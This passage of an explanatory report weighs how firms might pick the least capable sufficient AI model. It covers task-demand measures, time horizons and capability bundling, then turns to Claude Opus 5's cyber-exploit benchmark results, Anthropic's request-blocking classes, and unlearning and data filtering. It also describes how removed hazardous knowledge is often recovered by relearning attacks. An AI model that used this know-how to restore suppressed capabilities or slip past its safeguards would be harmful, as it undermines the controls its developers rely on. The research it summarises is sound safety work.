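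Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second, while the scores of the other four systems largely overlapped. The order hardly changed from one activity to the next. For every activity, employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities, such as planning, language and memory for facts. The systems were fairly similar in language and factual knowledge, but the Gemini 3 models were much better at planning and integrating information. The order changed mainly for social activities. For building rapport, the small model GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the four weaker systems.

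The study gives a firm a good idea of which system best matches an activity, but for most activities that is the strongest one. To find the weakest system that would suffice, the firm would need a pass mark, which the scores don't include. Prunty and colleagues explain that this is because the questionnaire measures how important each ability is to an activity, not how much of it the activity requires. A clerk who sorts mail and a lawyer who drafts merger contracts might both give 40 of their 100 points to language, although the lawyer needs far more language ability. The scores therefore compare systems without estimating how often any of them would succeed, and Prunty and colleagues say the scores don't replace a pilot.

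They would have preferred to rate workplace tasks on the same demand scales as the test items. That would have required either employees willing to rate large numbers of individual tasks or collections of real tasks for a language model to rate, and for most jobs no such collections exist. The scales are usable, but probably the biggest practical obstacle to demand profiles is that few organisations have a representative record of their own work to apply them to.

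Even with better records, employees may overlook abilities that they use without thinking, and few of them chose spatial reasoning or awareness of their own thought processes. An AI system may also do the work differently from a person. In an example from Prunty and colleagues, human programmers rely on planning and practised routines, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. A profile of what the job demands from a person may therefore overstate how much of one ability a model needs and understate how much it needs of another. The study also tested models without a scaffold, which can make up for a model's weaknesses with software that keeps notes or tracks objects.

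### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures how demanding a task is more simply, by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its researchers run a model on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fit a logistic curve to its success rate against task length, much as Zhou and colleagues do for demand levels. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

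The two horizons can be far apart. In METR's estimates from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. By these estimates, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the less capable model for someone who can accept failure half the time, but not for someone who needs an 80% success rate. The differences between the models are within the margin of error, so this reversal may not be real, but the gap between Opus 4.5's own two horizons is much larger, at more than a factor of ten.

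Few businesses would accept even an 80% success rate. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to a 98% success rate gives a horizon of about 22 seconds, but the curve is unreliable that far from the middle of the data. At 98%, a few faulty tasks or badly marked answers could account for most of the failures.

METR's estimates are also less reliable for the most capable models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and it has too few very long ones. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Estimates below that limit have also changed. METR put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes when it revised its tasks in January 2026, and a correction that March lowered the figures for recent models by up to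 20%. Zhou and colleagues also lack items that are hard enough for the best models, which get a good share of even the hardest ones right. These problems matter less to a firm looking for a weak model than to someone tracking the frontier.

Time is a natural unit, and an employer can often estimate it without a theory of cognition. Romero and colleagues think that measuring tasks in hours of a software engineer's time makes comparisons between people and AI more meaningful, but they point out that the people timed are a very specific group and that the measure doesn't extend to every kind of cognitive task. Measuring by time also mixes length with difficulty. Ten simple additions take ten times as long as one but need no more skill at arithmetic, which is why Zhou and colleagues rate length separately. Length does cause failures, though. A model that gets each addition right 98% of the time,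 with independent errors, gets all ten right only 82% of the time.

The time horizon is of little use to the mail firm. A clerk needs a few seconds to file a message, and even GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. The firm could conclude only that most models would file at least half of its mail correctly.

### Choosing the standard

Each of these methods requires a threshold success rate for judging whether a model is sufficient, and the right threshold depends on how much failures cost. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 requests a year. A weaker model gets 98% right and fails 2,000 times, while a stronger one gets 99.5% right and fails 500 times. If each failure costs 10 cents, the weaker model's 1,500 extra failures cost $150 a year, and hardly anyone would insist on the stronger model. At $100 per failure, they cost $150,000 a year.

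The task, the models and the test results are the same in both versions. If failures do little harm, the firm might reasonably set its standard at 98%, which makes the weaker model the least capable sufficient one. If they do serious harm, it might require 99%, and the weaker model would then be insufficient. The firm couldn't choose between these standards by studying the task's cognitive demands, because the harm from a failure depends on what happens after the model has answered. It may depend, for example, on whether a colleague would notice the mistake or whether the firm can undo it.

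An error may also cost a customer more than it costs the firm. If a wrongly filed message makes a customer miss a deadline, the customer may lose $100 while the firm loses 10 cents. A firm that counts only its own losses will set a lower standard than its customers would choose. The firm also has some freedom to pick a standard that suits the model it already wants. It can require 99% if it prefers the stronger model, or 98% if it prefers the cheaper one. Either way, it can truthfully say afterwards that it used the least capable model that met its standard. That claim is more informative if the firm fixed the standard before it saw the results.

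### Rare hard cases

An average can also hide which requests a model gets wrong. Suppose that 1% of the firm's requests are hard, such as a legal threat buried in a long, friendly letter. Of the 2,000 requests that the weaker model gets wrong, 1,100 might be routine and 900 hard. It would then get 98.9% of the 99,000 routine requests right but only 10% of the 1,000 hard ones. If the stronger model's 500 failures include only 100 hard requests, it gets 90% of the hard ones right. The firm's choice then depends mainly on how much it minds missing legal threats. A test on 1,000 old messages would include only about ten hard ones, which is very little evidence.

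It isn't obvious which demand level should count as the task's. The firm could use the average request, the hardest request in a hundred or the hardest it will ever receive. If it uses the hardest ever, almost any task that accepts free text from the public will need a very strong model, because somebody will eventually send a difficult request. The rule would then rarely exclude a model for being more capable than the task needs. If the firm uses the average, it accepts that the model will fail on most of the requests that matter most.

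A firm can avoid this choice if it can recognise the hard requests in advance and give them to staff. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system whose failures follow a pattern is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because an organisation can plan for failures it can foresee. In the invented case, if the firm could pick out every hard request, the weaker model would handle only the routine ones and get 98.9% of them right. But recognising a hard request can itself take skill, as with the legal threat in the friendly letter.

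### Open-ended and changing jobs

Mail sorting at least has a fixed set of correct answers. A role such as "coding assistant" covers everything from renaming a variable to finding a fault that appears only when two programs run at the same time. The demands depend on what users ask for, and users will probably ask for harder things once they see that the model can handle them. A firm that installs a weak assistant may therefore see only simple requests in its records and conclude that the model was sufficient.

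In the supplement to the published version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) say that no fixed benchmark can represent all the uses of a general-purpose model, and that nobody can test every task it might do. They propose instead to predict whether a model will succeed at a task from the model's abilities and the task's demands. This approach still has a gap for coding, because their collection leaves out tasks that have several valid answers or need long ones, and most programming requests have many valid answers.

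If a firm says only that it needs a "reasoning model" or an "agent", nobody can work out how much capability it needs, because these labels are also too broad. Microsoft's summary notes that a single model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests demand different amounts of it. Lassiter and Bent (2026) explain in *Defining AI Agents* that people use "agent" for a system that calls a software tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that adapts its behaviour over time, and that each needs a different kind of evaluation.

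Demands can also change after a firm has chosen its model. Prunty and colleagues expect the demands of work to shift much more slowly than AI capabilities do, which is a good reason to measure them. They also think it highly likely that a system in use will meet combinations of demands that were not tested. In the invented case, suppose the share of hard requests rises from 1% to 3% because the firm has started selling a more complicated product. If the success rates on routine and hard requests stay the same, the weaker model's overall rate falls from 98% to 96.2%, and the stronger model's falls from 99.5% to 99.3%. If the firm requires 98%, the weaker model is no longer sufficient, even though the model itself has not changed. A claim that a model is sufficient therefore needs to say when it was true, and the firm has to keep checking a sample of the results.

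### Acceptance standards for narrow tasks

Businesses have long set standards for work without a general measure of capability. A company that outsources its data entry can write a maximum error rate into the contract and check a sample of the work. The mail firm can do much the same with a model. If its clerks used to misfile one message in 50, then 98% accuracy is a sensible minimum, and the firm can test the model on old messages without measuring its general capability.

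This works well when staff can agree on the correct answer, the firm knows roughly what a mistake costs, and next month's inputs will look like last month's. Sorting mail and reading totals from invoices usually meet these conditions. For such tasks, the lack of an accepted measure of demand is not a major obstacle to showing that a model is sufficient. Wang and colleagues' task-specific models, which developers build around known correct answers, are the clearest case. A coding assistant does not fully meet any of these conditions, so a firm that wants to set an acceptance standard must first break the job into narrower tasks, and the standard will cover only those tasks.

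Even for narrow tasks, a standard designed for people may not be strict enough for a model. Clerks who misfile 2% of the mail probably make most of their mistakes on messages that anyone would find confusing. A model with the same error rate might misfile every message in Portuguese. Prunty and colleagues warn that AI systems have uneven capabilities, so human intuitions about where they will struggle are unreliable. To catch such failures, the firm can set a separate minimum accuracy for each group of messages it cares about, provided it thinks of the right groups and has enough old messages from each to test the model.

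## Why do the capabilities of a general model come as a bundle?

Suppose the mail firm has set its standard and found a general-purpose model that meets it. The model can also write malicious code, a skill the firm doesn't need and doesn't want it to have. If the model were ordinary software, an administrator could probably remove that skill in an afternoon.

### Removing functions from ordinary software

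A mail server often comes with other functions, such as a calendar and a file-transfer service. If a firm uses only the mail, its administrator can uninstall the file-transfer program and block the network port it listens on. Security engineers call this least functionality, and NIST, the American standards agency, includes it in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Least privilege alone would not achieve this, since a program with few privileges may still contain unneeded functions that an intruder could use.

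The administrator can remove the file-transfer service because its programmers wrote it as a separate piece of code. The administrator can find its files, delete them, and check that the port no longer responds. Sometimes another function depends on the service. For example, the calendar might use it to send attachments. But that dependency is in the code, so a programmer can find it and decide what to do about it.

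Training adjusts all of a language model's weights together, without recording which ones serve which skill. Developers don't write a separate section of weights for a skill such as writing malicious code. The strong correlations between benchmark scores suggest that models tend to gain skills together, but they don't show why.

A developer who wants a narrow model could train it only on the task, or train a broad model and extract a narrow one from it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates what can go wrong with each approach.

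### Learning a skill through its parts

The first experiment uses strings of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four simple subtasks, a small neural network has to determine whether the number of ones at four positions is odd or even, a property called parity. Each simple subtask has its own four positions. In a composite subtask, the network has to find the parity of all 16 positions together. Four extra bits at the start of the string indicate which subtask to solve. The network gets only examples with the correct answers, so it has to learn which positions matter.

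Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five subtasks and another 40 on the composite subtask alone. Of the networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite subtask within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. None of the networks trained only on the composite subtask learned it.

The composite subtask is so hard because a partial solution scores no better than guessing, so the network's score gives no sign that it is close. A network that has found 15 of the 16 right positions still answers correctly only half the time, since the missing bit is as likely to change the answer as not. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with only 635,376 possible sets of positions for a simple subtask.

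Once a network can compute the four simple parities, the composite one is easy, because it is the parity of those four results. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks compute the simple parities in their first layer and combine them in the second. Consistent with this, only 16 of 40 networks with a single, wider layer and about the same number of weights learned the composite subtask, and those 16 learned it more slowly. But even single-layer networks did better when trained on the mixture than on the composite subtask alone, so combining results across layers can't be the whole explanation.

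The experiment explains one fairly modest kind of bundling. The additional skills were all components of the target skill, so a network that can do the composite subtask almost has to have them. The experiment doesn't show that a good coding model must also know about Roman history. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also point out that a self-driving car doesn't need training on a broad collection of text.

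Some skills that seem unnecessary to a firm looking for the least capable sufficient model may be ones the model needed in order to learn the job. A model that finds faults in programs, for example, presumably had to learn to read programs first. But for most real tasks, a developer has no list of the component skills and so can't tell which parts of the broad training data were necessary.

### Where a network stores its skills

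The second approach is to train a broad network and then delete whatever the task doesn't need. This is harder than uninstalling the file-transfer service because a network's skills usually share neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. In this arrangement, called a distributed representation, each piece of knowledge is a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns.

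One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks need to represent more things than they have neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent three topics, one at a time. It could use the activations (1, 0) for cooking, (−0.5, 0.87) for chemistry and (−0.5, −0.87) for medicine, which point in three evenly spaced directions. If someone deletes the second neuron, chemistry and medicine both become −0.5, and the network can no longer tell them apart. If someone deletes the first neuron, cooking becomes zero while chemistry and medicine remain distinguishable, so neither deletion removes chemistry alone.

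Michaud and colleagues looked for this problem in networks that had learned two unrelated composite parity skills, each with its own set of bits. They tried to keep one skill and remove the other by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. For each neuron $g$, they measured its relevance to the wanted skill as

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^*)\right]\right|$$

where $L$ is the network's error on an example of the wanted skill, $\theta$ is the full set of weights, and $\theta_g^*$ is the same set with neuron $g$ removed. A neuron scores close to zero if the network does the wanted task equally well without it. They then deleted neurons in order, starting with the least relevant.

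Accuracy on the wanted skill soon fell, but another 1,000 steps of training often brought it back. A network can't learn the composite skill from nothing in so few steps, so part of it must have survived the pruning. Even when Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as the wanted skill could tolerate, they could often recover some of the unwanted skill too. With the same tasks and network design, the result still depended heavily on the random numbers from which training started. In some networks, the two skills were separate enough for pruning to remove one of them permanently.

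Further training could also undo the entanglement. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the wanted skill for 10,000 steps while penalizing the size of each neuron's weights as a group, which pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron towards zero together. Afterwards they could prune more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. So in these small networks the bundle was a product of ordinary training, which doesn't reward keeping unrelated skills separate.

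Michaud and colleagues also compared ways to make a small network that recognises only the even handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a larger network that recognised all the digits generally gave a better combination of network size and training data than training a small network from scratch or training one to imitate the larger network (distillation). Only pruning could consistently produce networks with fewer than 25 neurons.

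They then tried a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The narrow task was predicting the next token in Python code. They deleted the components that appeared least relevant to Python and retrained what was left on more Python. This took much less data than building an equally good small model from scratch or by distillation. But when they deleted components at random and retrained the model in the same way, it performed about as well. In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. By the time the model pruned by relevance had returned to the original's prediction error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301.

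If the model had kept Python in its own set of neurons, we would expect random deletion to do more lasting damage than careful pruning. Michaud and colleagues take the result as a sign that the relevant features are spread widely, but two things weaken this evidence. First, measuring the effect of every deletion in a language model takes too much computation, so they estimated relevance from the model's gradients (how its error responds to small changes in the weights). These estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true effects for neurons but only 0.05 for the channels between layers, so careful pruning of the channels was close to random. Second, careful pruning did better at first, and the gap closed only with retraining. The model may have had components that mattered more for Python, and retraining may have rebuilt the ones it had lost.

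Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better. They also didn't test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python. This is the most important missing result for the rule about least capable models, because a model that has lost half its neurons but kept its Python ability may also retain much of its ability in chemistry.

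Their paper ends with the question of whether a general model is a large collection of specialised mechanisms, each handling a particular kind of task, or mostly one general algorithm that it applies to everything. The answer may determine how far developers can separate a general model's capabilities. If the model is a collection of mechanisms, a developer could in principle extract only the few that a job needs. But if its ability comes mostly from one general algorithm, a narrow model as strong as the general one would need that algorithm too, and with it much of the generality.

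### Claude Opus 5 and cybersecurity

Networks that count ones and zeros can show that bundling is possible, but not how much of it occurs in the models that firms buy. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, provides some evidence about those models. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on testing before release, the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic still found it much better at them than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and thinks the improvement probably comes from general gains in capability. Outside cybersecurity, the model improved most at coding, computer use and long office tasks, and a better programmer is probably also better at finding and exploiting flaws in programs.

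The card compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. All these results are for models without their safeguards. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner doesn't want.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average stages of an exploit completed, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
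| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets in which the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets in which it took control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software without hints about where to look. In the Firefox test, the model starts from a collection of known crashes and has to turn one into an exploit. CyScenarioBench measures whether the model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack.

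Anthropic's documents differ on one of these figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that Opus 4.8 succeeded on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that it failed on 61.5%, which matches the 38.5% success rate in the table, so the figure in the Mythos 5 card is probably an error.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks and reported that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 overall. Opus 5 completed an attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, which no model has completed yet, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model completed the third simulation, an industrial control system. A real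 attack would be harder, because the simulated networks had no staff responding to the attack and the model began with access to the network.

If general training alone produced these gains, a firm that buys the best available coding model will also get one that is good at attacking computers, whether or not the developer intended it. The release of Opus 5 is something like a natural experiment on this question, but an imperfect one. Anthropic trained the model partly on public internet material, which includes many security tutorials and reports of software flaws. A model can learn a lot about attacking computers from this material without any training aimed at cybersecurity. So the result doesn't show that security skills would appear in a model trained without such material, and filtering it out of the training data might still weaken those skills.

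The comparison with Opus 4.8 may also exaggerate the effect of general progress. Opus 4.8 is an upgrade of Opus 4.7, and when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said it had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities in particular. If some of that reduction carried over to Opus 4.8, part of the jump to Opus 5 could be a return to the level expected of a model with its coding skill. Anthropic hasn't established that the reduction carried over, and the jump is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

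The smallest gain was on CyScenarioBench, whose developer keeps the test scenarios private so that models can't train on them. This small gain could mean that published material about known flaws helped Opus 5 on the other tests. But CyScenarioBench also measures a different skill, planning a whole operation, and Opus 5 may have improved less at that.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into complete exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* why Anthropic treats these as separate abilities. Their main concern about Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, was that it could both develop flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

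Mythos 5 may be better at exploits mainly because it is stronger overall. The evidence that Anthropic gave it special training in exploits, and that this explains the gap, is poor. If targeted training did explain it, that would suggest a developer could keep the most dangerous skill out of a model by not teaching it. But according to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. In the results Anthropic published alongside Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 70.8% of the Firefox attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5 later. If the article is right, a model can get further than Opus 5 without targeted training.

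The gap shows that some capabilities in the bundle are fairly loosely linked. Two models can be about equally good at finding flaws while one produces far more working exploits. A firm that needs a model to find flaws in its code, but not to write exploits, therefore has a reason to prefer Opus 5 to Mythos 5, though Opus 5 still produced 99 complete exploits in testing.

The simulated networks may have hidden this difference because the UK institute built them around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can often use these without developing a new exploit, which might be why the institute found the two models so similar.

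### When the wanted and unwanted tasks are the same

Michaud and colleagues separated two parity skills that depended on different bits, so nothing in the tasks linked them. Better training methods might also separate poetry from malicious code in a language model. They can't separate finding a flaw to fix it from finding a flaw to exploit it, because the model does the same work in both cases and the difference is in what someone does after the model reports the flaw.

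A capability is excess for a task if a system without it could still meet the standard, so the ability to write malicious code is excess for sorting mail, even if nobody yet knows how to remove it from a general model. But a firm that wants to check its own software needs the ability to find flaws, so that ability is not excess, although a criminal could use it too. The least capable model that suffices for the firm will still be of some use to an attacker, however much methods for separating skills improve.

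Anthropic dealt with this overlap in Opus 4.8 by dividing cyber requests into three classes. Some activities, such as developing computer worms, almost never have an innocent purpose. Others, such as developing exploits, have some legitimate uses but could do serious harm. Anthropic blocks both classes by default. It allows the third class, which includes looking for flaws, because legitimate uses are common.

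With Opus 5, Anthropic divides the third class further. The model may look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but the safeguards block requests to look for them in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive it. The work is similar, but defenders generally have the source code, whereas attackers often have only the compiled version. Anthropic is therefore guessing from the form of the code whether a user is a defender or an attacker. The guess will sometimes be wrong, since attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, and Anthropic concedes that some people have harmless reasons to examine compiled programs.

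Even building exploits has a defensive use. A company may hire specialists to break into its systems and find the weak points before a criminal does, and a researcher may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic lets such users apply to have some of the blocks lifted. They then use a model with the same weights as everyone else's, but the safeguards let more requests through.

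## Can one capability be removed from a model or withheld from its users?

The mail firm wants its general-purpose model to be unable to write malicious code. A developer could try to delete that skill from the finished model, train a new model that never learns it, or leave it in place and control who can use it. Deleting it is attractive because the developer keeps everything else the model learned in its original training.

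### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. The developer prepares two collections of text: a forget set $D_f$, covering what the model should lose, and a retain set $D_r$, covering what it should keep. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the training text more probable. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, makes the forget set less probable instead, usually with a second term that holds the rest of the model in place:

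$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[d(\pi_0, \pi_\theta)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text $x$, $d$ measures how far its predictions have moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to $d$. The first term has no lower limit, because the model can always assign a text a lower probability, so a developer who trains for too long can wreck the model. Other methods act on the model's internal activity. RMU, for example, pushes the activity that the forget set produces towards a random pattern.

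Researchers test the resulting model on both what it should have lost and what it should have kept. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the unlearning method RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. Its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, also fell, from 65.1% to 52.8%, so it had lost a good deal of other knowledge.

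Removed knowledge can often be recovered with little effort. When Xiao and colleagues tried to recover it, accuracy on the cyber questions rose back to 54.6%, almost the original level. Other researchers have found much the same with other methods. Xiao and colleagues think this is because unlearning mostly alters a few broad patterns of activity that many texts share, and those changes are the easiest to reverse. A combination of techniques that avoids these patterns did much better. It lowered cyber accuracy to 25.9% and left MMLU at 64.7%, and attempts to recover the knowledge raised cyber accuracy to only 31.6%. This is progress, but the figures come from one fairly small model.

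*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three degrees of success in unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops expressing the knowledge in response to ordinary prompts. In attenuation, the knowledge is weaker inside the model. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained from the start without the data it was meant to forget. None of the families of methods the survey covers achieves true forgetting. Suppression may be enough for a publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a novel, but Shankar and colleagues argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, because an attacker will not stick to ordinary prompts.

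Only the second and third degrees produce a less capable model, because suppression changes only the model's propensity.

### Refusing more while knowing as much

Cybersecurity is a hard case for unlearning because attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary and much of the same knowledge. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to separate hazardous from harmless uses with pairs of requests from the same field, one of each kind. For example, one request might ask how to exploit a flaw and the other how to check that a patch has fixed it. Ronchetti calculated which directions in the model's internal activity the harmless requests used most, and restricted the unlearning to the rest. In the altered layers, the harmless requests took up only 8% of the directions on average, which seemed to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

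The main version of the method gave these results on four small models:

| Model | Compliance with hazardous requests | Cyber multiple choice (WMDP) | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

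In a separate test on the Qwen model, compliance with open-ended hazardous requests fell from 17.92% to 1.54%, a reduction of 91.4%. (The figures in the table amount to a reduction of 83%.) Accuracy on the multiple-choice cyber questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, which suggests that the model retained almost all of the knowledge they test. Measuring compliance alone would therefore exaggerate how much of its ability to help an attacker the model had lost. Ronchetti accepts that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the underlying facts.

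The other models support this reading. SmolLM3 almost never refused hazardous requests before or after the procedure. Unlearning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse, which SmolLM3 lacked. Granite lost most of the cyber knowledge that the questions could detect, but it also lost 20 percentage points on the general exam. The same thing happened in every configuration where cyber accuracy fell substantially. The method therefore made models less willing to answer or worse overall, and it never removed a large amount of cyber knowledge and little else.

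Two of the paper's more encouraging results are weaker than they look. All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the harmless requests, but this figure includes wrong answers. Granite answered nearly all of them even after losing much of its general knowledge. Ronchetti tried to restore the Qwen model's cyber knowledge and saw no recovery, but the model had lost only about one percentage point, so there was very little to recover.

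Multiple-choice questions are also limited because recognising the correct option is easier than carrying out an attack. Ronchetti's procedure may have damaged the Qwen model's practical skill more than its factual knowledge. A test in which the model refuses can't show whether this happened, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the work.

### Which knowledge survives

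Some facts are harder to remove from a model than others. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested whether the connections between facts explain the difference. They used two subjects, the Harry Potter novels and the US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. For each, they drew a network of names, linking two names when the source texts mentioned them together. They counted a question as more entangled if it involved more names, or names closer to the centre of the network. They then asked four models 1,200 questions on each subject, before and after unlearning.

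Before unlearning, the models recalled entangled facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method retrains the model to give generic replies to questions about the subject. It left a weaker but still positive correlation, at 0.16 to 0.33, so the most entangled facts were the most likely to survive. Gradient ascent made the correlation negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so those facts were the most likely to disappear. This reversal appeared for both subjects and in all four models. When the researchers changed how entangled a question was while keeping its meaning, recall moved in the direction that each correlation predicted, so the link is probably causal.

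Shah and colleagues propose that the generic-reply method suppresses the model's answers but leaves the connections between facts intact, whereas gradient ascent damages the weights directly. A well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

The correlations after unlearning are fairly weak, and the largest, 0.33, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in recall. The networks also contain only links within each subject, so the study can't show whether removing a model's knowledge of hacking would damage its ability to program. But two methods applied to the same facts in the same model left different ones behind, so a developer can't predict from the subject alone which facts will survive.

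### Filtering the training data

If a skill is hard to remove, the developer could avoid teaching it by data filtering, which means leaving out training material that the model could learn it from. Developers usually remove whole documents, but this discards useful text when only a sentence or two is about the unwanted subject, and it can miss short passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead.

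Rathi and Radford didn't have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted the models to learn as little medicine as possible while still learning biology, the most closely related field. A small language model first labelled each token in the training text as medical or not, using the words on both sides because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. During training, they either left the medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker. They trained models of different sizes this way, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

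They express the effect as a compute slowdown. Let $L_0(C)$ be the error on medical text of an unfiltered model trained with an amount of compute $C$, and let $L_f(C)$ be the error of a filtered one. If $C'$ is the smaller amount of compute with which an unfiltered model would do equally badly, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}, \qquad \text{where } L_0(C') = L_f(C)$$

Rathi and Radford's largest models, when trained with medical tokens replaced by blanks, predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably imprecise, because the models span only about a factor of 100 in compute and the calculation seems to extend the trend line to models much smaller than any they trained.

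The exam results don't depend on that calculation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers to common health questions were correct less than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models' scores in the humanities and in sciences other than biology did not noticeably change. Token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology, as expected for a subject that shares so much text with medicine. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering documents reduced ability in biology more than filtering tokens did.

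These models are less capable at medicine, not just less willing to discuss it. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much material after token filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method. Rathi and Radford cite similar evidence from O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who filtered hazardous documents out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filtered model was about ten times more resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge than models with the best safeguards added after training.

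Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. If the trend continued to frontier models, filtering would work best where the risks are greatest. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend may reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a lot from the few passages that slip through the filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering gave little protection once the missing information was in the model's context. A firm that gives a filtered model internet access may therefore let it look up some of what the developer left out.

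Filtering also depends on accurate labels. The labels from Rathi and Radford's model differed from their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added more errors. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but that reduces the model's performance in every subject.

Medicine may also be easier to filter out than cybersecurity. A filter removes text about a subject, and much medical knowledge consists of facts that appear only in such text. If Opus 5 got better at attacking software mainly by becoming a better programmer, filtering out security tutorials would leave the part of the skill that comes from ordinary code. Rathi and Radford concede that their filter targets related knowledge and that the text that produces a dangerous capability may be harder to identify. They also say filtering is hard to get right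 for information with both good and bad uses.

### Training a skill into a removable part

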